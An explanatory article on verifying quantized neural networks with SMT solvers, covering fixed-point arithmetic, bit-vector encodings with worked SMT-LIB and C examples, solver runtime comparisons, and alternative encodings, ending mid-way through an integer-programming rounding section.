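# SMT-based verification of quantized neural networks, and what a yes-or-no answer can report

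## Quantized networks, the properties checked, and what an SMT solver does

A quantized neural network uses fixed-point numbers of a few bits for its weights and neuron values, so a processor can run it with integer operations alone. Such networks need little memory and power, so phones, cars and small medical devices use them. Verifying one means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region. Several research groups do this with SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. These programs decide whether a logical formula over numbers, strings of bits or similar objects has a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of values that makes the formula true.

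Testing, the usual alternative to formal verification, covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, define formal verification as any rigorous mathematical method that reasons logically about a system's behavior and provides guarantees against specified properties. A proof therefore covers only the property that someone wrote down, for the network that someone described to the solver.

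### Layers, and why deployed networks use few bits

A feed-forward network arranges its neurons in layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance the pixel values of an image. Every neuron in a later layer multiplies each value from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. In the hidden layers, those between input and output, an activation function then acts on the sum. The verification literature mostly treats the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The value of hidden neuron i is therefore

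x_i = ReLU(b_i + Σ_j w_ij x_j), with ReLU(x) = max{x, 0}.

A classifier has one output neuron per class and returns the class whose neuron has the largest value. Training fixes the weights and biases, so they are constants during verification, and the only unknowns are the inputs and the values computed from them.

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which range from roughly 10^-38 to 10^38 and take a lot of memory to store and energy to multiply. Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Large Models for Small Devices* that a language model with seven billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes in that format, 7 gigabytes with 8-bit integers and 3.5 with 4-bit integers. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) describes chips with much tighter limits, with a few hundred kilobytes of memory, clock speeds of 40 to 400 megahertz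 and a power budget in milliwatts. On such chips, an 8-bit integer multiply-and-add step uses about a twentieth of the energy of the 32-bit floating-point version, and many would need an extra circuit to do floating-point arithmetic.

Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, developed a scheme at Google for running a trained network with integers only, and a training procedure that preserves its accuracy. Much of the verification work starts from that scheme. Some quantized networks are used where an error could hurt someone. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, give the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which Tesla designed to run 8-bit quantized networks. Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic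 Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, point to medical implants, which must be small, use little power and may have to act without a physician.

### Fixed-point numbers

A fixed-point number is an integer read as a fraction whose denominator is a fixed power of two. With F fractional bits, the integer n stands for n/2^F. Downing and colleagues use the bit pattern 0010.1100, which is 2.75 in binary with four fractional bits. Removing the point leaves 00101100, the integer 44, and 44/16 is 2.75. The hardware stores only the 44, and the programmer keeps track of where the point goes.

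Quantizing a trained weight means multiplying it by 2^F and rounding the result to an integer. With F = 4, the weight 0.3 becomes 4.8 and then 5, which represents 0.3125. Rounding introduces a small error in every weight, and again in every layer, because products of fixed-point numbers have more fractional bits than the format allows.

Negative numbers use two's complement, the standard way for computers to store signed integers. In an 8-bit word, the leftmost bit counts as −128 instead of +128, while the other seven keep their usual values from 64 down to 1, so the word covers the integers from −128 to 127. With four fractional bits, −2.75 is stored as the integer −44, whose bit pattern is 11010100 because −128 + 64 + 16 + 4 = −44. The network can represent only multiples of 0.0625 from −8 to 7.9375.

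Industrial schemes often allow any scale factor, not just a power of two, and a "zero-point", an integer offset that shifts the range. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, was the first SMT work on networks with more than one bit per value. It uses only powers of two, which simplifies the arithmetic because dividing by 2^F is then just a shift of the bits to the right.

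A narrow range also changes the activation function. Plain ReLU has no upper limit, so a large sum could outgrow the word that has to hold it. Quantized networks therefore usually apply a capped version,

ReLU-N(x) = min{max{x, 0}, N},

which returns zero below zero, N above N, and x itself in between. Giacobbe and colleagues used N = 7 for a network that reads handwritten digits. In fixed-point form the cap becomes the integer 2^F·N, so with four fractional bits it would sit at 112. Downing and colleagues instead place the cap at the largest number the format can represent. Either way a hidden neuron has only finitely many possible values.

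### What a property looks like

A property is a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in a stated region. Write f for the network, φ for the condition on the input and ψ for the condition on the output. Nearly all properties in this field then have the form

for every input x: φ(x) ⇒ ψ(f(x)).

The property requires the output to meet ψ whenever the input meets φ, and places no requirement on the output for other inputs. Neural network verifiers have a common language for such properties, VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) present its current version in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. They revised the language partly because the old version gave users no way to state which kind of numbers the solver should reason about, although networks run in finite precision and solvers often treat them as real-valued.

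The property that researchers check most often is local robustness. It grew out of work on adversarial attacks, in which somebody changes an input so slightly that a person would not notice and the network nevertheless picks another class. Take an input a that the network classifies correctly as c, and a radius ε. Local robustness requires that

for every input y: |a − y|∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(y)) = c.

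The bars with the infinity sign denote the maximum norm, the largest change in any single input value. An image lies within ε of the original if no pixel value has changed by more than ε, however many pixels have changed. The inputs that satisfy the left-hand side make up the perturbation region. Choosing this region is a human judgment. *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Downing, 2023) describes it as picking modifications that should not meaningfully change the right answer. The region can be a small box around an image, but it can also let two measurements out of twenty vary over their whole range while the others stay fixed.

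Even a tiny ε gives a region with too many images to test one by one. Giacobbe and colleagues tested images of 28 by 28 pixels, each pixel an 8-bit gray value, with ε set to 1 and to 2. At ε = 1, each pixel can take three values, or two if it starts at either end of the gray scale. With 784 pixels, that makes between 10^236 and 10^374 images around a single digit.

Giacobbe and colleagues also used this form to check a network that predicts students' mathematics scores. The input condition describes two students who are identical except for gender, and the output condition requires their predicted scores to differ by no more than a bound β. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each student.

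### Satisfiability and the negation step

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable if none does. In Boolean logic, where variables are only true or false, "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable because it is true when p is false and q is true, while "p and not p" is unsatisfiable. The SAT problem is to decide whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable, and a SAT solver is a program that solves it.

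SMT extends the question to formulas about numbers, arrays or bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. A background theory fixes what the symbols mean, and the choice of theory can change the answer. For example, x + 1 < x has no solution over the integers, but it has one over signed 8-bit vectors, x = 127, because adding 1 wraps the value around to −128. The theory of bit-vectors suits quantized networks because it describes addition, multiplication, shifts and comparisons exactly as a processor carries them out.

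A property, though, is a statement about all inputs, while a solver looks for one assignment. Negation closes the gap. As SMT-LIB (2026), the reference standard for the input language of these solvers, puts the general rule, a formula is valid in a theory exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable in it. An implication fails only where its left side is true and its right side false. So the property fails exactly when some input meets φ and produces an output that does not meet ψ. The solver therefore receives

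φ(x) ∧ y = f(x) ∧ ¬ψ(y),

where the middle part is the network itself, spelled out layer by layer. A solution is a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. If there is no solution, there is no counterexample, and the property holds for every input in the region. For local robustness, ψ requires the output for the correct class c to be at least as large as every other output. Its negation is a chain of alternatives: class 0 beats c, or class 1 does, and so on through the classes.

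One neuron is enough to see this at work. Let the numbers have four fractional bits, and let the neuron halve its input, drop whatever the four bits cannot hold, and add a bias of 0.125. The property to check is that every input from 0 to 2 gives an output of at most 1. In integers, the input n runs from 0 to 32, the output is m = ⌊n/2⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the limit of 1 is the integer 16. The solver gets

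0 ≤ n ≤ 32 ∧ m = ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 ∧ m > 16.

The formula has a solution. At n = 32 the output m is 18, so the input 2 yields 1.125 and the property fails. Without the bias, m cannot exceed 16. The formula then has no solution, and that one answer from the solver shows that the property holds for all 33 inputs.

### Inside a bit-vector solver

Most bit-vector solvers rely on bit-blasting, which translates the whole formula into Boolean logic with one Boolean variable for every bit. *Bit-Precise Interpolation in Bitwuzla* (Niemetz and Preiner, 2026) describes the steps in Bitwuzla, a leading solver of this kind.

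The solver first simplifies the formula, using rewriting rules to replace expressions with smaller equivalent ones and removing whatever follows directly from the constants. It then translates the result into a circuit of AND gates and inverters. Adding two single bits, for example, gives a sum bit that is true when exactly one of them is true and a carry bit that is true when both are. Longer additions chain such pieces together. Multiplication needs far more gates. For two unknown 8-bit numbers, it takes 64 AND gates to form the partial products, and adding them takes more. In a network, one factor of each product is a known weight, so the solver can remove many of these gates.

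Bitwuzla first replaces the result of each multiplication or other computationally demanding operation on wide bit-vectors with a new variable. The loosened formula keeps every solution of the original but may also have false ones, so if it has no solution, neither does the original. If the solver finds a solution in which one of these results is wrong, it adds a constraint that excludes the error and tries again.

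The last translation turns the circuit into clauses. A clause is a list of Boolean variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. An AND gate with inputs p and q and output g becomes three clauses: "not g, or p", "not g, or q", and "g, or not p, or not q". The SAT solver then tries values for the variables, works out which other values each choice forces, and after a contradiction adds a clause that stops it from repeating the choices that caused it. If it finds values that satisfy every clause, reading the input bits as integers gives the counterexample.

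Bit-blasting can make a formula far larger, but in *Tackling Scalability Issues in Bit-Vector Reasoning*, Niemetz (2024) calls it surprisingly efficient in practice and credits modern SAT solvers.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it can prove every property that holds and find a counterexample to every property that fails.

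Many fast methods are incomplete because they compute a range for each neuron that contains all its possible values but usually some impossible ones too. Suppose such a method finds that the output for the correct class lies between 3 and 6, and that of a rival class between 1 and 4. The ranges overlap, so the method cannot determine whether the rival wins for some input or the overlap comes only from loose bounds. Searches that follow the network's gradient toward a misclassification often find a counterexample quickly, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Giacobbe and colleagues call both kinds of method incomplete, the first because it produces no attacks and the second because it can miss them.

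A correct solver working on an exact bit-vector formula is both sound and complete, because the formula has finitely many possible assignments and the search either rules them all out or finds one that satisfies it. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) obtains both guarantees with integer linear programming instead, which searches for integers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Completeness assumes unlimited time and memory, but an actual run can hit its time limit and return no answer.

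*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules for the annual competition for neural network verifiers. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong result, and gets nothing for a timeout. It earns the same for a counterexample whether that is the only one in the region or one of billions.

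That difference can matter a great deal to somebody choosing between networks. Downing and colleagues trained two networks to detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. They let two of the measurements vary over 33 values each, which gives a region of 1,089 inputs. One network misclassified 12 of them, about 1 percent, and the other 273, about 25 percent. A yes-or-no verifier, which returns only its verdict and a counterexample if there is one, would have reported a failure for both, and its user would not have learned how common failures were in either network.

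## Writing a fixed-point network as a bit-vector formula

To check a network, y = f(x), a solver needs it written as a formula. If the formula rounds or caps even one value differently from the chip, the solver checks a different network. In 2020, Giacobbe and colleagues worked out an exact formula in the first complete method for networks with several bits per value. They encoded the whole network as one formula in QF_BV, the quantifier-free logic of bit-vectors. Such a formula has no "for all" or "there exists", only variables for which the solver searches for values.

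### Three variables for each neuron

Take a network with F fractional bits, whose weights and biases are already integers. For every neuron i outside the input layer, the formula has three variables with one equation each:

s_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j

t_i = b_i + (s_i >> F)

x_i = clamp(t_i, 0, 2^F·N)

The variable s_i is the weighted sum of the previous layer's values. The operator >> is the arithmetic right shift, which moves a number's bits to the right and fills the gap on the left with copies of the sign bit. The last equation is the capped ReLU, and x_i is an input to the next layer.

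The shift is needed because multiplication changes the scale. With F = 2, the integer 3 stands for 0.75 and the integer 4 for 1.0. Their product, 12, stands for 0.75 only if the denominator is 16 instead of 4. A product has 2F fractional bits, and so does a sum of products. Shifting 12 right by two bits gives 3, which is 0.75 at the original scale. The bias already has F fractional bits, so it is added after the shift.

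Rounding happens only at this shift, once per neuron. With weights 3 and 2 and both inputs equal to 1, the sum is 5 and the shifted result is 1. A chip that shifted each product separately would get 0 + 0 = 0. The formula must therefore perform the same operations as the chip, in the same order.

Giacobbe and colleagues describe the scaling step in their text as cutting off the fractional part, which rounds towards zero, but encode it as an arithmetic shift, which rounds down. The two can give different results for negative sums. For the sum −3 and F = 2, rounding towards zero gives 0, while the shift gives −1. If the bias is zero or negative, the clamp hides the difference, because both results end up at 0. With a bias of 1, the neuron's value is 1 if the scaling rounds towards zero and 0 if it rounds down. Anyone who reuses the encoding has to find out which way the hardware rounds.

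In their follow-up paper, Henzinger and colleagues write the rounding as a floor, the largest integer that does not exceed the number. They also add the bias before the shift. Adding it before or after the shift gives the same result if the bias, stored at the sum's finer scale, is a multiple of 2^F, since ⌊(s + 2^F·b)/2^F⌋ equals ⌊s/2^F⌋ + b. A bias with extra fractional bits can change the rounded result. With F = 2, a sum of 3 and a fine-scale bias of 1 make 4, which shifts to 1, whereas the sum alone shifts to 0.

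For the clamp, the formula uses ite, the solver's if-then-else. The term ite(c, p, q) equals p if the condition c is true and q otherwise. Writing M for the cap 2^F·N, the last equation becomes

x_i = ite(t_i < 0, 0, ite(t_i ≥ M, M, t_i)).

Testing whether t_i is negative takes a look at only one bit, the leftmost.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the encoding on a classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, 890 neurons in all. The 106 neurons outside the input layer contribute 318 equations, which contain up to 52,544 products of a known weight and an unknown value. The encoding drops products whose weight is zero. The input values determine every other variable, so no two solutions of the complete formula have the same input.

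### Adding the region and the negated property

The equations describe the network for any input. To check local robustness around an image a, the formula also needs the perturbation region, which takes two comparisons per pixel:

a_j − ε ≤ x_j ≤ a_j + ε.

For pixels near black or white, the ends of the gray scale take the place of these limits.

The last part is the negated property. With z_0 to z_9 for the ten outputs and 9 as the correct digit, it is

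z_0 > z_9 ∨ z_1 > z_9 ∨ … ∨ z_8 > z_9.

This version of the formula does not count a tie as an attack. If two outputs are equal and the device picks the rival class, it misclassifies an input that the formula does not flag. Ties are more likely than in floating point because outputs of a few bits have few possible values. A user who knows how the device breaks ties can replace > with ≥ for the rivals that would win them.

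### Network A, worked in full

A network with one neuron is enough to show a complete query. Call it network A. It has two fractional bits and two inputs, x1 and x2, which are integers from 0 to 4 and stand for quarters, so the actual inputs run from 0 to 1. The weights are 3 and −2, that is, 0.75 and −0.5. The bias is zero and the cap is the integer 7, or 1.75:

h = clamp(⌊(3·x1 − 2·x2)/4⌋, 0, 7).

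The property to check is that h ≤ 1 for all 25 inputs, which means the actual output is at most 0.25. The query below is written in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, where text after a semicolon is a comment.

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-fun x1 () (_ BitVec 9))
(declare-fun x2 () (_ BitVec 9))
(declare-fun s  () (_ BitVec 9))
(declare-fun t  () (_ BitVec 9))
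(declare-fun h  () (_ BitVec 9))
; region
(assert (bvule x1 (_ bv4 9)))
(assert (bvule x2 (_ bv4 9)))
; weighted sum
(assert (= s (bvadd (bvmul (_ bv3 9) x1)
                    (bvmul (bvneg (_ bv2 9)) x2))))
; shift by two bits, bias 0
(assert (= t (bvadd (_ bv0 9) (bvashr s (_ bv2 9)))))
; clamp between 0 and 7
(assert (= h (ite (bvslt t (_ bv0 9)) (_ bv0 9)
             (ite (bvsge t (_ bv7 9)) (_ bv7 9) t))))
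; negated property
(assert (bvsgt h (_ bv1 9)))
(check-sat)
(get-value (x1 x2 s t h))
```

The operator comes before its arguments, so (bvadd p q) is p + q. The term (_ bv4 9) is the number 4 as a vector of nine bits. Each "assert" line adds a condition, and a solution must meet them all.

Comparisons have signed and unsigned forms because the same bits can represent a negative number or a large positive one. The region uses the unsigned bvule, "less than or equal". All negative values are far above 4 when read as unsigned numbers, so one comparison keeps an input between 0 and 4. The clamp needs the signed bvslt and bvsge because t can be negative.

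The solver can return "satisfiable" with x1 = 4 and x2 = 0. For this input, the weighted sum s is 3·4 − 2·0 = 12, or 000001100 in bits. Shifting the bits two places to the right gives 000000011, so t = 3. Clamping to the range 0 to 7 does not change this value, so h = 3. Since 3 is greater than 1, the negated property is true and the property fails. In actual values, the inputs 1 and 0 produce 0.75, three times the allowed 0.25. The solver could also return a different failing input, and another solver or another version of the same one may well do so.

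The inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 4 give a negative sum, s = 3 − 8 = −5, which is 111111011 in nine bits. SMT-LIB defines bvashr for negative numbers in three steps: invert every bit, shift right while filling with zeros from the left, and invert again. The first inversion gives 000000100, the shift gives 000000001, and the second inversion gives 111111110. This is −2, which equals −5/4 = −1.25 rounded down. The clamp then sets h to 0.

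If the property is instead h ≤ 3, the last condition becomes (bvsgt h (_ bv3 9)). The solver now returns "unsatisfiable", because the weighted sum never exceeds 12 and h therefore never exceeds 3 for any of the 25 inputs.

Network B differs from A in one sign. It has +2 in place of −2:

h = clamp(⌊(3·x1 + 2·x2)/4⌋, 0, 7).

Network B has the same inputs as network A and is checked against the same property, h ≤ 1. The only change in the listing is that the bvneg around the constant 2 is removed. The solver can again answer "satisfiable" with x1 = 4, x2 = 0 and h = 3, because the second weight has no effect when x2 is 0. It may therefore return the same answer and counterexample for both networks, although B breaks the property for far more inputs than A does.

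### How wide the sum must be

The listing's nine-bit width matters because the sum can wrap around in a narrower one. Every constant and input of network A fits into four bits, whose signed range is −8 to 7, so somebody might declare all five variables with that width. At x1 = 4 and x2 = 0, the sum 12 would then wrap around to −4, the shift would turn −4 into −1, and the clamp would turn −1 into 0, hiding the failure. No signed 4-bit sum exceeds 7, and 7 shifted right by two bits is 1, so h could never be greater than 1. The solver would correctly answer "unsatisfiable" for this formula, and its user would believe that a false property had been proven.

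The wrap-around is part of the theory's definition. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) defines addition and multiplication on m-bit vectors modulo 2^m, keeping only the remainder after division by 2^m. The operands and the result have the same width. In eight bits, 127 times 127 is 1, since 16,129 is 63·256 + 1.

To rule this out, Giacobbe and colleagues make the variables wide enough for the largest possible sum. A signed number of B bits lies between −2^(B−1) and 2^(B−1) − 1. The largest product of two such numbers comes from multiplying the lowest value by itself, which gives 2^(2B−2). A signed vector of 2B bits reaches 2^(2B−1) − 1, so any product fits. Adding up k products makes the bound at most k times as large, and a factor of k costs at most log2(k) further bits, rounded up. The safe width is

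2B + ⌈log2 k⌉.

The product of two 8-bit values takes 16 bits, and summing 784 products adds log2(784) ≈ 9.6 bits, rounded up to 10, for a width of 26 bits. Gray values go up to 255 and an 8-bit weight can be as low as −128, so the sum can fall to −784·255·128 = −25,589,760. A signed 26-bit vector can hold values down to −33,554,432, but a 25-bit one only down to −16,777,216. The later layers have fewer inputs per neuron, so they need only 22 bits for 64 inputs and 21 bits for 32.

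Network A has B = 4 and k = 2, so the rule gives the nine bits used in the listing. Five bits would have been enough, because the network's sums only range from −8 to 12. The rule allows for the worst possible weights, but a narrower vector is often enough for the actual weights. Henzinger and colleagues later used this to shrink the formulas.

Both operands of an addition must have the width of the result, so the encoding has to widen narrow values before it multiplies them. SMT-LIB's sign_extend operation does this by repeating the leftmost bit, so −2 goes from 1110 in four bits to 111111110 in nine. Barrett and colleagues added overflow tests to the theory in 2023, including bvsaddo for signed addition and bvsmulo for signed multiplication. A user who prefers narrow vectors can check with a separate solver query whether any allowed input makes one of these tests true.

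Using such a generous width also assumes that the chip's own sums never overflow. Giacobbe and colleagues justify this assumption by common practice on the platforms that run such networks. For a chip with a narrower accumulator (the register that collects the sum), the right formula would be the one in which sums wrap around on overflow.

### Two ways to add up 784 products

A processor computes a weighted sum with one accumulator. It adds the first product, then the second, and so on to the last. Copying this procedure gives what Giacobbe and colleagues call the linear layout. For four products it is

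((p1 + p2) + p3) + p4.

Their own proposal, the balanced layout, splits the sum into halves, splits each half again, and continues until only single products are left:

(p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4).

Both expressions have the same value for every input, because grouping the terms differently does not change the result of integer addition. This holds even when sums wrap around, since it is also true of addition modulo 2^m. Regrouping can change a floating-point sum. In 32-bit floating point, (1 + 10^8) − 10^8 is 0, because 1 + 10^8 rounds to 10^8, while 1 + (10^8 − 10^8) is 1. Regrouping is safe here only because the network computes with integers and rounds after the sum is complete.

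The balanced layout reduces the number of additions between a product and the finished sum. A neuron with 784 inputs takes 783 additions in either layout. In the linear layout the first product passes through all 783, while in the balanced one no product passes through more than 10. Across the three computed layers of the test network, the longest chain of such additions drops from 877 to 21.

Giacobbe and colleagues report that the balanced layout is faster but do not explain why. A plausible reason is that a SAT solver derives the consequences of each guess it makes, and a long chain of adders puts hundreds of undetermined intermediate sums between an input pixel and the output. With short chains, those consequences pass through fewer sums, and the clauses the solver learns from a contradiction may involve fewer variables.

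### Runtimes on the 890-neuron network

The effect was large in the experiments. Giacobbe and colleagues trained their classifier in floating point on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and it reached 94.7 percent accuracy. They then quantized it to five sizes, from 6 bits with two fractional bits to 10 bits with six. All five versions kept four bits for the sign and the integer part, just enough for the cap of 7. The inputs kept their original 8 bits.

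For each version they checked the robustness of 300 test images, the first 200 with ε = 1 and the other 100 with ε = 2. Every query had a limit of 16 hours on a machine with 14 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, which ran 14 queries at a time. The solver was Boolector, a specialist for bit-vectors and arrays. Its median times were:

| Bits | Linear layout | Balanced layout |
|---|---|---|
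| 6 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
| 7 | no answer in 16 h | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | no answer in 16 h | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | no answer in 16 h | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | no answer in 16 h | 8 h 58 min |

At 6 bits, regrouping the sums made the median query about eleven times faster. At 7 bits and above, Boolector finished no queries with the linear layout, so the speedup there cannot be calculated from the table. The method was useful only with regrouping, because the 6-bit network was a poor classifier and the network needed 7 bits to exceed 90 percent accuracy.

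Giacobbe and colleagues summarize the balanced column by saying that the runtime roughly doubles with each additional bit. That is fair as an average over the four steps, but the steps vary a lot. Going from 6 to 7 bits multiplies the median by almost five, and going from 8 to 9 by only one and a half. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. On 56 of the 300 images, at least one of the compared methods ran out of time, and those methods included Reluplex, a verifier for real-valued networks.

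Three other solvers failed even on the smallest network. Z3 and Yices2 reached the time limit at 6 bits with both layouts, and CVC4 ran out of memory with both. Giacobbe and colleagues did not try them on more bits. Balancing the sums therefore helped a solver that could already handle the smallest instances, but did not enable the other three to solve them.

This ranking is from 2020, and all the solvers have changed since. Bitwuzla has succeeded Boolector, and cvc5 has succeeded CVC4. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) cover 10,703 bit-vector formulas, with a limit of 20 minutes each. Bitwuzla solved 10,498 of them and Yices2 almost as many, at 10,491. cvc5 solved 9,938, and three entries based on Z3 solved between 8,656 and 9,370. These results don't show whether Yices2 could now handle the MNIST network, because the competition draws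 its formulas from many applications, and a formula with tens of thousands of multiplications by constants is unusual.

### Writing the products for the solver's benefit

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three equations per neuron to prove that a chip design behaves as specified. A small network is trained to serve as the proof. Its output must never rise as the design runs, and must fall whenever the design passes through certain marked states. Since the output cannot fall forever, the design can visit those states only finitely often. The SMT solver Bitwuzla must then confirm that the trained network meets both conditions for every possible step of the design.

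Negative numbers slowed Bitwuzla down considerably in these experiments. The team therefore separated the weights by sign, so that each neuron computes one sum over its positive weights and another over the absolute values of its negative weights, then subtracts the second from the first. This might help because multiplying by a constant in binary takes one shifted copy of the other number for each 1 in the constant. In nine bits, −2 (111111110) takes eight copies, while 2 (000000010) takes one.

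They also replaced the multiplications with shifts and additions. Any positive integer is a sum of powers of two, and multiplying by a power of two is a left shift, so five times x becomes (x << 2) + x. A solver that translates everything into gates would produce similar adders on its own, but only after its earlier simplification steps had handled the multiplications in some other way.

With both changes, the tool completed 180 of 194 verification tasks within five hours each. Although the networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons in the standard setting, checking them took longer than training them in 97 percent of the tasks. Part of the checking time comes from the chip design, which is encoded in the same formula as the network.

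The same rewriting works on the example. In network A, the weighted sum 3·x1 − 2·x2 becomes

((x1 << 1) + x1) − (x2 << 1),

and the query no longer contains a multiplication.

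## Other encodings: a fixed-point theory, program code, integer constraints and Boolean logic

Writing a network as a bit-vector formula requires tracking scale, width and rounding by hand. A fixed-point theory leaves part of this work to the solver. Other encodings start from existing program code or replace the bits with integers, and Boolean logic is enough for one-bit networks. Each encoding makes some hardware features easy to express and others hard.

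### Fixed-point numbers as a theory of their own

*An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) defines a background theory whose objects are fixed-point numbers. Until then, the developers of each tool for fixed-point programs had formalized the arithmetic in their own way, which made it hard to compare tools or share test problems. The theory has a sort, or type, for signed numbers, `(_ SFXP tb fb)`, and one for unsigned numbers, `(_ UFXP tb fb)`, where `tb` is the total number of bits and `fb` is the number of fractional bits. For example, a signed 8-bit weight with four fractional bits has the sort `(_ SFXP 8 4)`.

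Every arithmetic operation takes an overflow mode, either saturation or wrap-around. Saturation replaces a result outside the range with the largest or smallest number in the range. Wrap-around works as it does for ordinary bit-vectors. Multiplication and division also take a rounding mode, up or down. Addition and subtraction don't need one because both operands have the same denominator.

The theory rounds first and deals with overflow afterwards. Baranowski and colleagues justify this order with unsigned numbers of three bits, two of them fractional, which run from 0 to 7/4 in quarters. Suppose the exact result is 7.5/4 and the modes are rounding up and wrap-around. Rounding gives 8/4, which is out of range and wraps to 0. In the opposite order, the overflow step leaves 7.5/4 alone because it is less than 2, and rounding then produces 8/4, which the format cannot represent. (The paper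 prints the starting value as 7.5, but its intermediate results only fit 7.5/4.)

The theory requires the operands and result of an operation to have the same sort, which is inconvenient for neural networks. Multiplication therefore rounds every product, whereas the networks in the previous section round once per neuron, after the sum. To round only once, the formula must convert the values to a sort with twice as many fractional bits, compute the sum in that sort, and convert the result back.

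The grouping of a sum can change its result under saturation, but not under wrap-around. With a range from −8 to 7, 5 + 4 saturates to 7, so (5 + 4) − 3 gives 4, while 5 + (4 − 3) gives 6. On a chip with saturating sums, the balanced layout is therefore safe only if no intermediate sum can overflow.

Baranowski and colleagues wrote two translations of their theory for existing solvers. In the first, a fixed-point number becomes a bit-vector of the same length. Wrap-around then takes almost no work, because the solver only keeps the lowest bits of the rounded result. In the second, the number becomes the fraction it represents, and the solver works with real numbers. Rounding then requires converting reals to integers, and wrap-around requires computing a remainder. Both operations are non-linear.

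To compare the two, they translated 218 floating-point problems from the SMT-COMP collection into fixed-point problems of the same width, with half the bits fractional. They tested each problem under all four combinations of rounding and overflow mode, for 872 in all. Five solvers ran on the bit-vector version, and four of them also ran on the real-number version, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. No two solvers gave contradictory answers. The bit-vector version usually led to fewer timeouts and crashes, and its results were similar in all four configurations. On the real-number version, solvers generally timed out more often under wrap-around than under saturation, which the team attributes to the non-linear operations.

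The test problems were general floating-point formulas, so they are weak evidence about formulas with thousands of multiplications by constants. The team used the bit-vector translation for its own networks, a cart-pole controller and a predictor of exam scores.

### Checking the C program

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, start from the network's source code. They use ESBMC, a software model checker, which translates C code into a formula and has an SMT solver search for a run that violates an assertion. The group's own tool is called QNNVerifier. In this style, network A from the previous section takes five lines:

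```
int x1 = nondet_int(), x2 = nondet_int();
assume(x1 >= 0 && x1 <= 4 && x2 >= 0 && x2 <= 4);
int t = (3*x1 - 2*x2) >> 2;
int h = t < 0 ? 0 : (t > 7 ? 7 : t);
assert(h <= 1);
```

The function nondet_int() returns an arbitrary integer. The "assume" line limits the search to the perturbation region, and the "assert" line contains the property, which the model checker negates automatically. Either line can contain any Boolean condition that C allows.

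The code still has to match the device. Sena and colleagues replace ordinary arithmetic with functions such as fxp_mult and fxp_add, which compute in a chosen fixed-point format. In their example of a weighted sum, fxp_mult rounds each product to that format before fxp_add adds it to the total. A chip that rounds only once per neuron needs different code. The method also covers only single-threaded programs, although many networks run on parallel hardware.

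Starting from code makes it possible to use existing tools to shrink the problem. Interval analysis, for example, works out the smallest and largest value each variable can take. Sena and colleagues give an example with two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and three neurons that compute 2x − 3y, x + 4y and 3x + y before a ReLU. Only the first sum can be negative, so the model checker can drop the other two ReLUs. The team adds the intervals to the program as further "assume" lines. Another technique, slicing, removes every neuron that the assertion does not depend on.

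The method also handles activation functions that are curves, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and the closely related hyperbolic tangent. The theory of bit-vectors has no exponential function, so Sena and colleagues replace these curves with lookup tables and bound the error. If N evenly spaced samples cover an interval of length L, neighboring samples are L/(N − 1) apart. A function whose slope never exceeds λ changes by at most λL/(N − 1) over that distance. The error therefore stays within ε if

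N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε.

Because the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, keeping the error to at most 0.01 between −20 and 20 takes 1 + 40·0.25/0.01 = 1,001 samples. Outside that interval, the curve is so flat that one value on each side is enough.

Sena and colleagues advise keeping ε far below the step size of the fixed-point format, which can make the table large. But a fixed-point input can take only finitely many values, so the table can instead have one entry for each value. With six fractional bits, there are 2,561 inputs from −20 to 20, and the only error within that interval comes from rounding the output.

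### Rounding as a pair of inequalities

Integer linear programming (ILP) solvers accept only linear inequalities and have no shift operation, so rounding needs another form. Let s be the weighted sum and d the number of fractional bits to drop. Rounding s/2^d to the nearest integer n, with halves going up, is the same as adding one half and rounding down:

n = ⌊s/2^d + 1/2⌋.

A number rounds down to n exactly when it is at least n and less than n + 1, so

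n ≤ s/2^d + 1/2 < n + 1.

Subtracting one half everywhere and multiplying by 2^d gives

2^d·n − 2^(d−1) ≤ s < 2^d·n + 2^(d−1).

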